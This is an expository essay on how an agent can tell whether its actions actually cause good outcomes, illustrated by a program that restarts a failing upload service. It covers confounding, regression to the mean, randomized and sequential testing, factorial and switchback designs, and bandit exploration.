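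Under the original assumptions, further successes soon add almost no evidence that restarting helps, because they are almost as likely if it has no effect. After ten successes in ten restarts, the chance that the next retry after a restart succeeds is 11/12 if restarting has no effect and 12/13 if it helps.

Suppose that the program now makes ten plain retries as well, and k of them succeed. The probabilities of the two rows together are:

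no effect: ∫ s^(10+k) (1 − s)^(10−k) ds

helps: (2/11) ∫ q^k (1 − q)^(10−k) (1 − q^11) dq

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − q^11)/11 comes from averaging r^10 over all values of r above q. The number of possible orders of successes and failures is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels. With nine successes, the "no effect" integral is 1/420, or 0.00238. The "helps" expression is (2/11)(1/110 − 1/462), or 0.00126, so the ratio is 0.53. This is how the other results compare:

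| Plain retries | Evidence ratio for an effect | Probability of an effect, from even odds | Ratio if r is drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None made | 1.83 | 65% | 1 |
| 3 of 10 succeed | 224 | 99.6% | 123 |
| 7 of 10 succeed | 3.1 | 76% | 1.7 |
| 9 of 10 succeed | 0.53 | 35% | 0.28 |
| 10 of 10 succeed | 0.17 | 15% | 0.09 |

Every row has the same ten successes after a restart. The results of the plain retries determine whether the combined evidence is overwhelming for an effect or fairly good against one.

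The last column shows how much the answer depends on the priors, the assumptions made before seeing any results. Drawing r first roughly halves every ratio. The evidence for an effect remains strong when three of ten plain retries succeed, but becomes hardly worth mentioning when seven do.

When the plain retry succeeds nine times in ten, ΔP is positive (1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1) but the ratio of 0.53 favours no effect, because "helps" covers every possible size of improvement. Most of the pairs of success rates it allows have a plain retry that works much less than 90% of the time, and these pairs fit the result poorly. A hypothesis that allowed only small improvements would fit better. The ratio is therefore evidence against a restart that helps by an unknown and possibly large amount, but ten tries of each kind can't rule out an improvement from 90% to 95%.

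The probability of an effect after a run of successes also depends on the probability before it. Someone who thinks that only one such fix in ten really works starts at 10%. If plain retries succeed seven times in ten, the run would raise that to only about 26%, compared with about 96% if they succeed three times in ten.

A run of successes is much stronger evidence that an action helped when the agent already knows the base rate. Suppose the agent knows from thousands of earlier attempts that plain retries work 70% of the time, and wants to test whether a restart raises this to 90%. Ten successes in a row have probability 0.9^10 = 0.349 if the restart has this effect and 0.7^10 = 0.028 if it has no effect, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Each further success multiplies the ratio by 9/7 and each failure divides it by 3, so the ratio no longer has an upper limit. The agent also doesn't need to know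 how much a restart helps. If the success rate with a restart is equally likely to be anywhere from 70% to 100%, the ratio after ten successes is still about 10.5 to 1.

A run of successes is weak evidence of causation when the base rate is high. If 95% of plain retries work, then even if restarting never fails, ten successes in a row are only 1/0.95^10, or about 1.7, times as likely as they would be if restarting had no effect.

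These calculations all assume that retries with and without a restart happen under the same conditions. If the 70% came from a busier season, or the program restarts only when something has gone badly wrong, the result doesn't measure the effect of restarting.

### Acting after a bad result

Agents often act because something has just gone wrong. Suppose the upload service handles ten files an hour, each upload has a 70% chance of success, and one hour doesn't affect the next. The program restarts the service after any hour with five or fewer successes, which is about 15% of hours. Those hours average 4.6 successes, and the hours after a restart average 7.0.

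The restart therefore appears to add 2.4 successes an hour, although it does nothing. The restarts followed unlucky hours, and the next hours had ordinary luck. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one when luck contributed to the first. It also happens after good results. Hours with nine or ten successes average 9.2, and the hours after them average 7.0 again, so any change the program made after very good hours would appear to do harm.

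The psychologist Daniel Kahneman met this error while teaching flight instructors in the Israeli Air Force. When he told them that praise works better than punishment, one experienced instructor objected that cadets he praised for a fine manoeuvre usually did worse on the next attempt, while those he shouted at for a bad one usually did better. Kahneman realised that the instructor's observation was right but his explanation was wrong. A cadet's performance varies from flight to flight, so the flight after an unusually bad one will probably be better, whether or not anybody shouts. To demonstrate this, he had each instructor throw two coins at a target behind him. Most of those who did best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who did badly improved, though nobody had praised or punished them.

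How far a result regresses depends on how much of it was luck. If scores vary equally from one occasion to the next and have correlation ρ, a simple linear model gives:

expected next score = average + ρ × (this score − average)

In the upload example ρ is 0, so the whole shortfall disappears. If faults persist and ρ is 0.5, an hour with 4.6 successes is followed by an average of 5.8 in the next hour, so half of the shortfall disappears by itself.

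A useless restart can then look either helpful or harmful, depending on the comparison. Comparing the hours before and after a restart shows a rise from 4.6 to 5.8, which makes restarting look helpful. But hours that don't follow a restart average about 7.2, so comparing them with hours that do makes restarting look harmful. A fair comparison would use equally bad hours after which the program didn't restart the service, but there are none, because its rule is to restart after every hour that bad.

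### The greedy casino

An agent can also act in response to circumstances that it knows nothing about. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, constructed a fictional casino to show what this does to its record. The casino has two slot machines. It has found that two things together predict which machine a gambler will pick: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know that these things influence them. Each of the four combinations is equally common, and the casino sets the payouts accordingly. Bold figures mark the machine that gamblers naturally choose:

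| Chance of winning | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time, the average of the four bold figures. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and inspectors check this by assigning people to machines at random. Under random assignment, machine 1 pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, and so does machine 2. The casino therefore passes the inspection, even though its customers normally win at half the legal minimum rate.

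Each machine wins 15% of the time when gamblers choose it and 30% of the time when the inspectors do, so the machines look equally good in both sets of data. But a gambler who always plays the machine he was *not* about to choose wins 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% of the time in the four situations, or 45% overall. This is the best anyone could do even knowing the hidden circumstances. The gambler needs to know only which machine he was about to play, because his inclination is evidence of the circumstances that produced it.

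Standard learning algorithms fail in this casino. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a plausible success rate for each machine from its current estimates and plays the machine with the highest draw. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the ordinary version compares only the machines' overall averages, which are tied. In simulations of 1,000 plays, this version fell about 150 wins short of the best policy, as random play would ((0.45 − 0.30) × 1,000 = 150). A version that also considered the gambler's intended choice, and started with data on how gamblers fared when they followed their inclinations, fell short by about one win.

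Bareinboim and colleagues did not need tied machines to get this effect. In a second set of payouts, machine 1 wins 40% of the time and machine 2 only 15% when gamblers choose for themselves. Set at random, machine 2 is slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. The same four ways of playing give these win rates:

| How the gambler chooses | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Follows his inclination | 15% | 27.5% |
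| Plays a random machine | 30% | 36.25% |
| Always plays the better machine on average | 30% | 37.5% |
| Does the opposite of his inclination | 45% | 45% |

Doing the opposite works here only because of how the casino set its payouts. In another casino, following the inclination might be best. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) proves for such problems that the best policy that takes the intended action into account is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because an agent can always ignore its intention. When no hidden circumstance affects both the choice and the reward, knowing the intention does not help.

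Bareinboim and colleagues compare their artificial casino to a case in which doctors prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. Suppose the wealthier patients are better nourished and would have recovered without the drug, while poorer patients, who seldom get it, tend to react badly to it. The doctors' records then make the drug look more effective than it is.

### When an agent can trust its own record

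Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own experience normally avoids the gamblers' problem. If X includes every direct cause of an action A, then the outcome Y satisfies:

P(Y | X, do(A)) = P(Y | X, A)

An agent can work out the causal effect of an action from its own record if it accounts for everything that led it to act. For example, an ice-hockey player may have an injury that affects both how often she shoots and how often she scores. She knows about the injury and can allow for it, but a coach who doesn't know may misjudge the value of shooting. A learning program is arguably in the player's position, because it has access to the causes of its own choices.

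An agent's own action is not automatically an intervention, but it can be as good as one if the agent has recorded what caused the action. The casino's gamblers do not meet this condition because they don't know what causes them to act. Programs may also fail to meet it. A restart might come from a timeout elsewhere in the software that the learning part of the program does not detect, or a developer might read a log that leaves out the server traffic.

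Recording the causes isn't always enough, though. The upload program that restarts only in light traffic could note the traffic before each retry, and the equation would then hold. But the record would still contain no plain retries in light traffic and no restarts in heavy traffic, so the right-hand side of the equation could not be calculated. The program would have to try both actions in both kinds of traffic, and choosing at random is the surest way to do that.

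### Models that take their own actions as evidence

Like the hockey coach, a model trained on other people's records has information about what they did but not everything they knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what can happen when such a model starts to act for itself. The paper considers sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items so far. Language models are the best-known kind.

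In a simple example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from a record that shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The prize appears every time, so the model correctly learns that P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1. If the model now picks a box itself, without any information about where the prize is, P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. But if it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will predict the prize with certainty, whichever box it picks.

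The error is easiest to trace in Bayes' rule. Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. The two ways of updating are:

action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action. When the model chose the action without access to θ, the choice contains no new information about θ, so the factor should be left out. As Ortega and colleagues point out, the model can then learn only from the action's effects.

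They also tried a case with repeated choices. One of five slot-machine arms is the best and pays 75% of the time, while the others pay 25%. An expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates this expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. After the model tries one arm, the two ways of updating give that arm these chances:

| | No reward | Reward |
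|---|---|---|
| Takes its own choice as evidence | 33% | 82% |
| Takes its own choice as an intervention | 8% | 43% |

With the wrong update, failure makes the arm look *better*. The expert is six times as likely to pick an arm when it is the best as when it is not, but a missing reward is only three times as likely from a bad arm as from the best one, so each failure doubles the odds on the arm relative to any other arm. Skinner's loop needed an occasional accidental reward to maintain the habit, but here taking the action makes the agent more likely to repeat it even without a reward.

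Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one run with the wrong update, the model chose the same bad arm 19 times, although it gave a reward only five times. In another, it also settled mostly on a bad arm, and in the third it found the best one. All three runs with the correct update moved towards the best arm. Six short runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic shows why the wrong update tends to make the model stick with one arm.

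*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) notes that the error should be large when most clues about the hidden fact come from the expert's choices, and small when most come from how the environment responds. In the slot-machine example, suppose the expert picked the best arm only 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%. A choice would then multiply the odds on an arm by about 1.7, and a failure would divide them by 3, so the model's confidence in a bad arm would fall even with the wrong update. If the model can observe the hidden fact directly, the two updates agree.

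As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues proposed letting the model act during training while an expert shows what he would have done at each step. This teaches the model to predict the expert's choice without treating its own earlier choices as the expert's. However, the expert must be available throughout training, and they considered learning the same thing from a fixed set of recordings an open problem.

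Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested another remedy, retraining the model on the results of its own actions. They first trained it on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the code, but part of it changed from game to game, so the model had to guess that part. Because the experts never got it wrong, the model learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too. Retraining cut a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model became much better at predicting whether it had succeeded, but its accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

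Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same error could contribute to false statements by language models. A model that guesses who wrote a research paper may then treat its guess as evidence, as if a knowledgeable person had written it, and base further claims on it. Developers already train language models extensively on the models' own outputs, which should reduce the problem if this account is right. But Douglas and colleagues tested only small models in simple games, and left full-scale language models to later work.

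Later studies did find that a language model's mistakes can lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, over long sequences of simple steps, models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in the context, the text the model can see. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve this. Keeping only the most recent steps in the context helped considerably, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything earlier. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size but absent when models reason at length before answering.

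These results fit Ortega and colleagues' account but don't confirm it, because a model that only copies what is common in its context would behave similarly. Schmied and colleagues observed such copying when they filled a model's history with repetitions of one action. The smallest Gemma2 model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the action with the best results so far. Copying and mistaken inference call for different remedies, because a more varied history might help a model that merely copies, even if the actions in it were no better informed.

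A real mistake also usually changes the environment as well as the model's history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier experiments inserted mistakes into a model's history but had no environment where those mistakes had consequences. If a bad restart leaves the upload service with the wrong settings, later uploads may fail because of the settings, because the model is repeating itself, or both. Deleting the bad restart from the history would remove a misleading example, but also the model's only clue that the settings need repair.

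## How to test an action by withholding and varying it

The upload program restarts the service before every retry, so its log has no plain retries to compare with. It can get some by occasionally leaving the restart out, as long as nothing that affects the upload also affects that decision. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the action and the outcome precisely. The action is restarting the service and nothing else, so the script that also renews the login token won't do. The alternative is a plain retry after an equally long pause, and the outcome is whether that one retry succeeds. This step exposes bundled actions.
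2. Withhold the action on some occasions. The plain retries measure the base rate, so the program can no longer mistake a high base rate for an effect.
3. Let a random draw decide which occasions. Light traffic can't influence a coin, so this step removes confounding.
4. Keep everything else the same. Both kinds of retry get the same settings and time limit. Otherwise a second difference could come bundled with the restart.
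5. Fix the number of trials beforehand, or a stopping rule that allows for repeated looks. This limits how often chance passes for an effect.
6. Compare the two success rates, and give the difference with its margin of error. The margin shows how much of the difference could be chance.
7. Repeat the test under changed conditions. A second test is another check on chance, and it may show that the effect exists only in some circumstances.

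### What the random draw does

Suppose that a coin toss now decides for the program that used to restart only in light traffic, and that restarting still does nothing. Over 200 failures, the expected results are:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% |
| Plain retry | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% |

The old log had a gap of 40 points between restarts and plain retries, and here there is none. In the causal diagrams that Kaddour and colleagues use, arrows run from causes to effects, and an intervention deletes the arrows that lead into the action. The coin deletes the arrow from traffic to restarting. Traffic still affects the upload, but restarts now meet the same mixture of traffic as plain retries:

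P(success | restart) in the old log = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.90

P(success | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Tossing a coin balances traffic between the two actions only on average, so in a short test the restarts may happen more often in light traffic. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for engineering and computer science students, recommends blocking, which means grouping trials that share a circumstance and trying both actions in random order within each group. The program could pair failures that happen close together and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the restart. In this example, pairing lowers the variance of the difference between a restart and a plain retry from 0.42 to 0.34, so the program needs about a fifth fewer pairs for the same precision.

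Before each toss, the program should also record which action it would have chosen. In the greedy casino, a gambler's inclination was a clue to hidden circumstances, and random assignment loses that clue unless the program records it.

### How many trials

Krishnamachari gives a formula for the number of pairs a test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference the test should be able to detect, and s² is the variance of the difference between the two results in a pair. The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, so if the action has no effect, the test will wrongly report a positive or negative effect 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true difference is Δ, the test will detect it 80% of the time.

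The outcome of a trial that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p). If retries succeed 90% of the time after a restart and 70% without one, and the trials are independent, then s² = 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04 = 58.9, so the program needs 59 restarts and 59 plain retries. The formula is approximate, and exact tests may need somewhat more trials.

Smaller effects take many more trials:

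| Success rate after a restart (plain retry: 70%) | Difference | Trials of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | 59 |
| 80% | 10 points | 291 |
| 75% | 5 points | 1,248 |
| 71% | 1 point | 32,644 |

Because the formula divides by Δ², halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. With two failed uploads a day, the program could detect a 20-point improvement in about two months, but a 5-point improvement would take more than three years.

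Suppose that 53 of 59 restarts and 41 of 59 plain retries succeed. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34. This is good evidence that restarts help, but only a rough measure of how much.

If 70% of each kind of trial had succeeded, the interval would run from about −17 to +17 points. That wouldn't show that restarts are useless. Krishnamachari's method for supporting such a claim is to decide beforehand how large a difference would still not matter, and then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. For a margin of 5 points, the program would need at least 646 trials of each kind.

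The formula also assumes each trial is independent. If one restart precedes ten uploads in the same hour, those uploads share whatever state the service is in. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the ten count as only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent uploads. Krishnamachari warns that treating a million packets from one simulated network run as a million experiments can make a confidence interval absurdly narrow. He advises beginners to reduce each independent run to a single number and use the number of runs as the sample size.

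### Stopping early

Stopping a test as soon as the results look good can make a useless action seem to work. Suppose restarts do nothing and the program stops as soon as they are ahead. The two retries in a pair have different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and when they do, either is equally likely to be the one that succeeded. Reaching ten differing pairs takes about 24 pairs on average. Those ten results can come in 1,024 equally likely orders, and restarts take the lead at some point in all but 252 of them. The program therefore has a 75% chance of stopping with restarts ahead within the first ten differing pairs.

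An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem if the program repeats it after every pair. Such a test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the action has no effect. A program that tests once and claims an effect when the p-value is below 5% will be wrong in 5% of the cases where there is none. If it tests five times at equal intervals, it will be wrong in about 14%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that someone who keeps going until the p-value reaches 5% is certain to get there eventually, and that even within 10,000 observations the error rate can more than double. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) calls this sampling to a foregone conclusion. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, cite a survey in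 which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

One solution is to fix the number of trials in advance and check the results only once, at the end. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) notes that clinical researchers often use group sequential methods, which let them stop early at planned checks. An anytime-valid test keeps its false positive rate within the chosen limit however often the experimenter checks.

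Turner and colleagues' version for two success rates is simple enough to do by hand. The program first guesses the two rates, say 90% and 70%. It starts with an evidence score of 1, and after each pair it multiplies the score by one of these numbers:

| Result of the pair | Multiply the evidence by |
|---|---|
| Only the restarted retry succeeds | 1.69 |
| Both succeed | 0.98 |
| Neither succeeds | 0.75 |
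| Only the plain retry succeeds | 0.44 |

Each number is the probability of the result at the guessed rates divided by its probability if both retries succeed 80% of the time, which is the midpoint of the guesses. For the top row this is (0.9 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.2) = 1.69. The program claims an effect when the score reaches 20.

If restarts have no effect, the average multiplier is at most 1, whatever the real success rate. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler with no edge, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one coin into 20. This limit holds even if the program checks the score after every pair. A bad guess about the rates makes the test slower to detect a real effect but doesn't increase false alarms. Ten pairs in which both actions succeed every time multiply the score by 0.85, which counts slightly against the restart.

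If the guessed rates are correct, the score takes about 50 pairs on average to reach 20, though an unlucky run can take far longer. A test with a fixed number of trials that also checked only for improvement would need about 47 pairs for 80% power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any valid test designed for N observations has an anytime-valid version that gives the same result after all N, so looking early need not reduce power at the planned end.

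A score of this kind also lets an experimenter add data after a disappointing test. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a scientist who plans to toss a coin 280 times and call it biased if at least 154 tosses are heads. If fewer come up, she can't toss it more and repeat an ordinary test, because the first attempt has used up the whole 5% allowance for error. With an evidence score, she can toss the coin 50 more times and multiply the old score by the new one. She must include every batch and decide how to score each one before seeing it. She also can't switch to this method after an ordinary test has failed.

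#### Testing an agent's changes to itself

Some language-model agents rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of problems. They repeat this test many times without allowing for chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the test with a betting score. The agent tries the old and new instructions on the same problems. Each problem solved only with the new instructions multiplies the betting score by 1.5, and each one solved only with the old instructions halves it. The agent adopts the change if the betting score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new instructions.

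ZayxShawn tried this with small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, where no large improvement was available. The usual rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of which did not help when checked on fresh problems. The betting test adopted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well, so these runs support testing in general more than the betting test in particular. The betting test's caution also lost some of the available improvement when there was more to gain. It gained 14 points on average out of a possible 18 or so. Each result comes from only three to five runs.

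Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that the error guarantee covers one change tested on fresh problems. It no longer holds if an agent first picks the best of several changes or reuses the same problems. In experiments whose design they had registered in advance, two other cautious rules did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. ZayxShawn's weakest model lost 4.9 points by adopting useless changes, but Hu and Tang found no such decline in those experiments.

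### Changing one thing or several

Keeping everything else the same can hide an effect when two actions work only together. Suppose that a fifth of failed uploads are due to an expired login token, and that the service reads its token only when it starts. Renewing the token alone doesn't help, because the running service still uses the old one. Restarting alone makes it read the expired token again. These are the success rates:

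| | Keep the old token | Renew the token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 70% | 70% |
| Restart | 70% | 90% |

A program that starts in the top left cell and changes one thing at a time will find that neither restarting nor renewing the token helps on its own. It will drop both and never try them together, which is the combination that works, no matter how many trials it runs.

A factorial design tries every combination of actions and assigns one to each trial at random. Restarting makes a 20-point difference with a new token and none with an old one. When one action's effect depends on another like this, statisticians call it an interaction. R. A. Fisher argued that experimenters usually have no grounds to assume that factors act independently. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes his point that finding an interaction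 requires testing one factor both with and without the other.

Fisher also argued that factorial designs are efficient. If restarting and renewing the token acted independently, testing them in two separate experiments of 118 trials each would take a total of 236. A factorial experiment could test both with about 118, because each trial counts towards both comparisons. Interactions take more trials to measure. Detecting the 20-point interaction in the table with 80% power takes 142 trials in each cell, or 568 in all. To test only whether doing both beats doing neither, 59 trials of each are enough.

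*Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) rejects the rule of changing one factor at a time. Krishnamachari considers it a reasonable, low-effort start when there are many factors, as long as the experimenter remembers that it can't detect interactions. Ten yes-or-no actions have 1,024 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests a planned subset of them, which is enough to estimate each action's average effect and some chosen interactions. Ten actions have 45 pairs, so a full analysis of single actions and pairs involves 55 tests. At the 5% level, nearly three of these on average would show an effect by chance even if no action had any. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

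A factor can be something the agent doesn't control. The program can't choose the traffic, but it can compare restarts with plain retries separately in light and heavy traffic. In a simulation by Krishnamachari, a rule that always ran the job closest to completion cut average completion time by 63% when the computer was lightly loaded and by 92% when it was busy, a difference that a single average would have hidden. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) treats an effect's hardly varying with background conditions as partial grounds for hoping that it will hold in new situations.

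### Carry-over and drift

The calculations so far assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. Suppose that a restart raises the success rate from 70% to 90% for the next two retries. If the program tosses a coin before every retry to decide whether to restart, half of its plain retries will come right after a restarted one and also succeed 90% of the time. Plain retries will then succeed 80% of the time on average, so restarting will seem to add 10 points, even though always restarting is 20 points better than never restarting.

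William Cochran formally described this risk in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). The usual remedy is a switchback experiment, which turns the action on or off for a whole block of time. With blocks of ten retries, only the first plain retry in a block can benefit from an earlier restart, so the error shrinks from 10 points to about 1. Dropping the first retry of every block removes the remaining error.

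Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how much carry-over lengthens experiments on systems where the effects of past actions gradually fade. Halving the error of a standard switchback takes an experiment eight times as long, compared with four times without carry-over. Discarding the data from the start of each block brings this back close to four times. But the remaining data measure the effect of a lasting policy, so they can miss a benefit that comes only from the first restart after a long stretch without one.

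Longer blocks also mean fewer random draws. If the program chooses three days out of six for restarts, there are only 20 ways to choose them. Even if the three restart days are the best three, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%, no matter how many files the program uploads each day. With four days out of eight, there are 70 ways, and the p-value can fall to 2.9%. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a test that allows for carry-over, but its guarantee holds only if the experimenter knows how long the carry-over can last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes finding this out with a series of switchbacks.

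Drift is easier to handle. Suppose the server improves during the test, so that the base rate rises steadily from 60% to 80%. If all the plain retries come first and all the restarts afterwards, a useless restart will appear to add 10 points. Testing the two actions in pairs, in random order within each pair, removes this bias because neither action tends to come later. The effect itself can still change, however. If a software update fixes the fault that made restarts useful, the old result no longer applies and the program has to test again.

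### Delayed rewards and single occasions

When a reward comes late, the experimenter should decide before the test how long to wait, and count every trial only after that time has passed. Suppose a successful upload takes one minute but a failure registers only after an hour. A program that counts whatever has finished after ten minutes will count only successes. If retries after a restart also finish more slowly than plain retries, an early count can favour either action regardless of how often it works. Trials with overlapping waiting periods also need separate outcomes. Two restarts on the same server within an hour may not have them, though restarts on different servers may.

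When a situation happens only once, the agent can still test the action in other situations of the same kind, assuming that they are alike in the ways that matter. Or it can look for traces of a mechanism, such as a log entry showing that a process had hung and that the restart ended it.

Random timing can help even within a single event. Suppose an outage has begun and the program can retry every five minutes. Before starting, it picks one of the next 20 retries at random and restarts the service just before that one. If restarting does nothing, the service will recover when it would have anyway, so the chance that the first success falls on the chosen retry is at most 1 in 20. A match is therefore fairly good evidence that the restart worked. But if the service recovers before the chosen retry, the test provides no evidence about restarting, and waiting for that retry may prolong the outage.

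### When the agent cannot withhold the action

A safety rule might require the program to restart after every failure. The program might still be free to vary how soon it restarts, which would show the effect of the delay but not the effect of restarting itself.

The program can also use natural variation, for example, if the restart command sometimes failed or the rule came into force on a certain date. Comparing retries with and without a restart gives the causal effect if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects success. The program can adjust for differences in traffic if it recorded the traffic, but not for a circumstance it never noticed. Comparing the months before and after a new rule also mixes the rule's effect with drift.

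An instrumental variable needs a different assumption. It is something that changes how often the agent acts but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose that restarts usually need approval from another computer, which is sometimes down for maintenance on randomly chosen days. The program restarts before 80% of retries when that computer is running and 30% when it is down, and retries succeed 86% and 76% of the time. The estimated effect of a restart is:

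(0.86 − 0.76)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20

The maintenance schedule must meet the same conditions as the coin toss in Woodward's theory, except that it needn't determine every decision about whether to restart. One condition is that maintenance affects uploads only through restarts. The data can sometimes cast doubt on this assumption but can't prove it, and even small violations can distort the estimate. If maintenance also slowed the network, directly lowering the success rate by 5 points, the estimate would rise from 20 points to 30. If maintenance changed the restart rate by only 5 points, a direct effect of 1 point would shift the estimate by 20 points.

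The estimate is also an average over only those retries where the approval computer determined whether the program restarted, provided that maintenance never makes a restart more likely. It excludes failures so serious that the program restarts regardless. If restarts help those failures more than others, the rule is more useful than the estimate suggests.

In a simulator, the program can skip the restart any number of times, but the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about why uploads fail. If its designer assumed that failures were independent accidents, restarts won't help in the simulation, even if real services sometimes hang. Krishnamachari includes checking the simulator among his ten minimum requirements for a defensible result. Real logs from a program that always restarts can confirm only the simulated restarts. Checking the simulated retries without a restart requires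 real ones, perhaps from a test server where the restart rule doesn't apply.

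## When a test is worth its cost

Testing an action means sometimes withholding it, which loses rewards if the action works. Without a test, an agent may keep repeating a useless action, wasting time or other resources each time. If restarting the service raises the success rate from 70% to 90%, the 59 plain retries in a test bring about 12 fewer successes than 59 restarts would have (59 × 0.20 = 11.8). If restarting takes two minutes and does nothing, a program that never tests it and restarts after each of the next 5,000 failed uploads will waste 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.

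To compare the two losses, let n be the number of times the test withholds the action, and N the number of later occasions on which the agent can use the result. Let u be the probability, before the test, that the action is useless. If it works, it raises the probability of a reward by Δ. Each reward is worth v, and taking the action costs c. If the test always gives the right answer, it is worth running when:

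u × N × c > n × [(1 − u) × Δ × v − c]

The left side is the expected saving from dropping a useless action. The right side is the expected loss during the test. Each time the agent withholds the action, it gives up the expected benefit but saves the action's cost.

Suppose each failed retry takes up 30 minutes of somebody's time, so v = 30 and a restart that works saves an average of six minutes. If the restart has a 50% chance of being useless, the left side is N minutes and the right side is 59 × (3 − 2) = 59 minutes. The test saves time overall if more than 59 uploads will fail after it. If the chance is only 10%, that number rises to about 1,000. A restart that took no time would never be worth testing in this way, since dropping it would save nothing.

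Real tests can give wrong results. If a test has 80% power and the program drops the restart whenever the result isn't significant, it will drop a useful restart 20% of the time. At u = 10%, this mistake loses an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.72 minutes per later failure, while dropping useless restarts saves at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes. The program would do better not to test than to use this rule. It should combine the result with its earlier odds, and drop the restart only if the expected benefit is then less than two minutes.

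### Spreading the test over time

Bandit algorithms test actions while using them. The simplest, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the action with the best record, but picks at random with a small probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it chooses the one with the worse record 5% of the time. If restarts have the better record, the program would need about 1,180 failed uploads to collect 59 plain retries. It would also keep exploring after that. Over 5,000 failures, it would make about 250 plain retries, which would lose 50 successes if restarts work, compared with 12 in the fixed test. Reducing ε over time limits this loss but makes the program slower to detect a change.

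Thompson sampling explores more when it is less certain. The program can start by treating every success rate r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the probability density of r is proportional to r^s (1 − r)^f, which has a mean of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). One step might go like this:

1. So far, 18 of 20 restarts and 3 of 4 plain retries have succeeded. The means are 19/22, or 86%, and 4/6, or 67%.
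2. The program draws one rate at random from each distribution and gets 83% for restarts and 88% for plain retries.
3. It converts these into minutes and subtracts the cost of a restart. Restarting is worth 0.83 × 30 − 2 = 22.9 minutes, and a plain retry is worth 0.88 × 30 = 26.4, so it makes a plain retry.
4. The retry fails. The mean for plain retries falls to 4/7, or 57%, and the program uses the new distribution next time.

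Before this step, the program had a 27% chance of choosing a plain retry. The failure lowered that chance to 12%, and a success would have raised it to 35%. A program that had restarted ten times, succeeded every time, and never tried a plain retry would still choose one 15% of the time, because it has no evidence about how well one would work.

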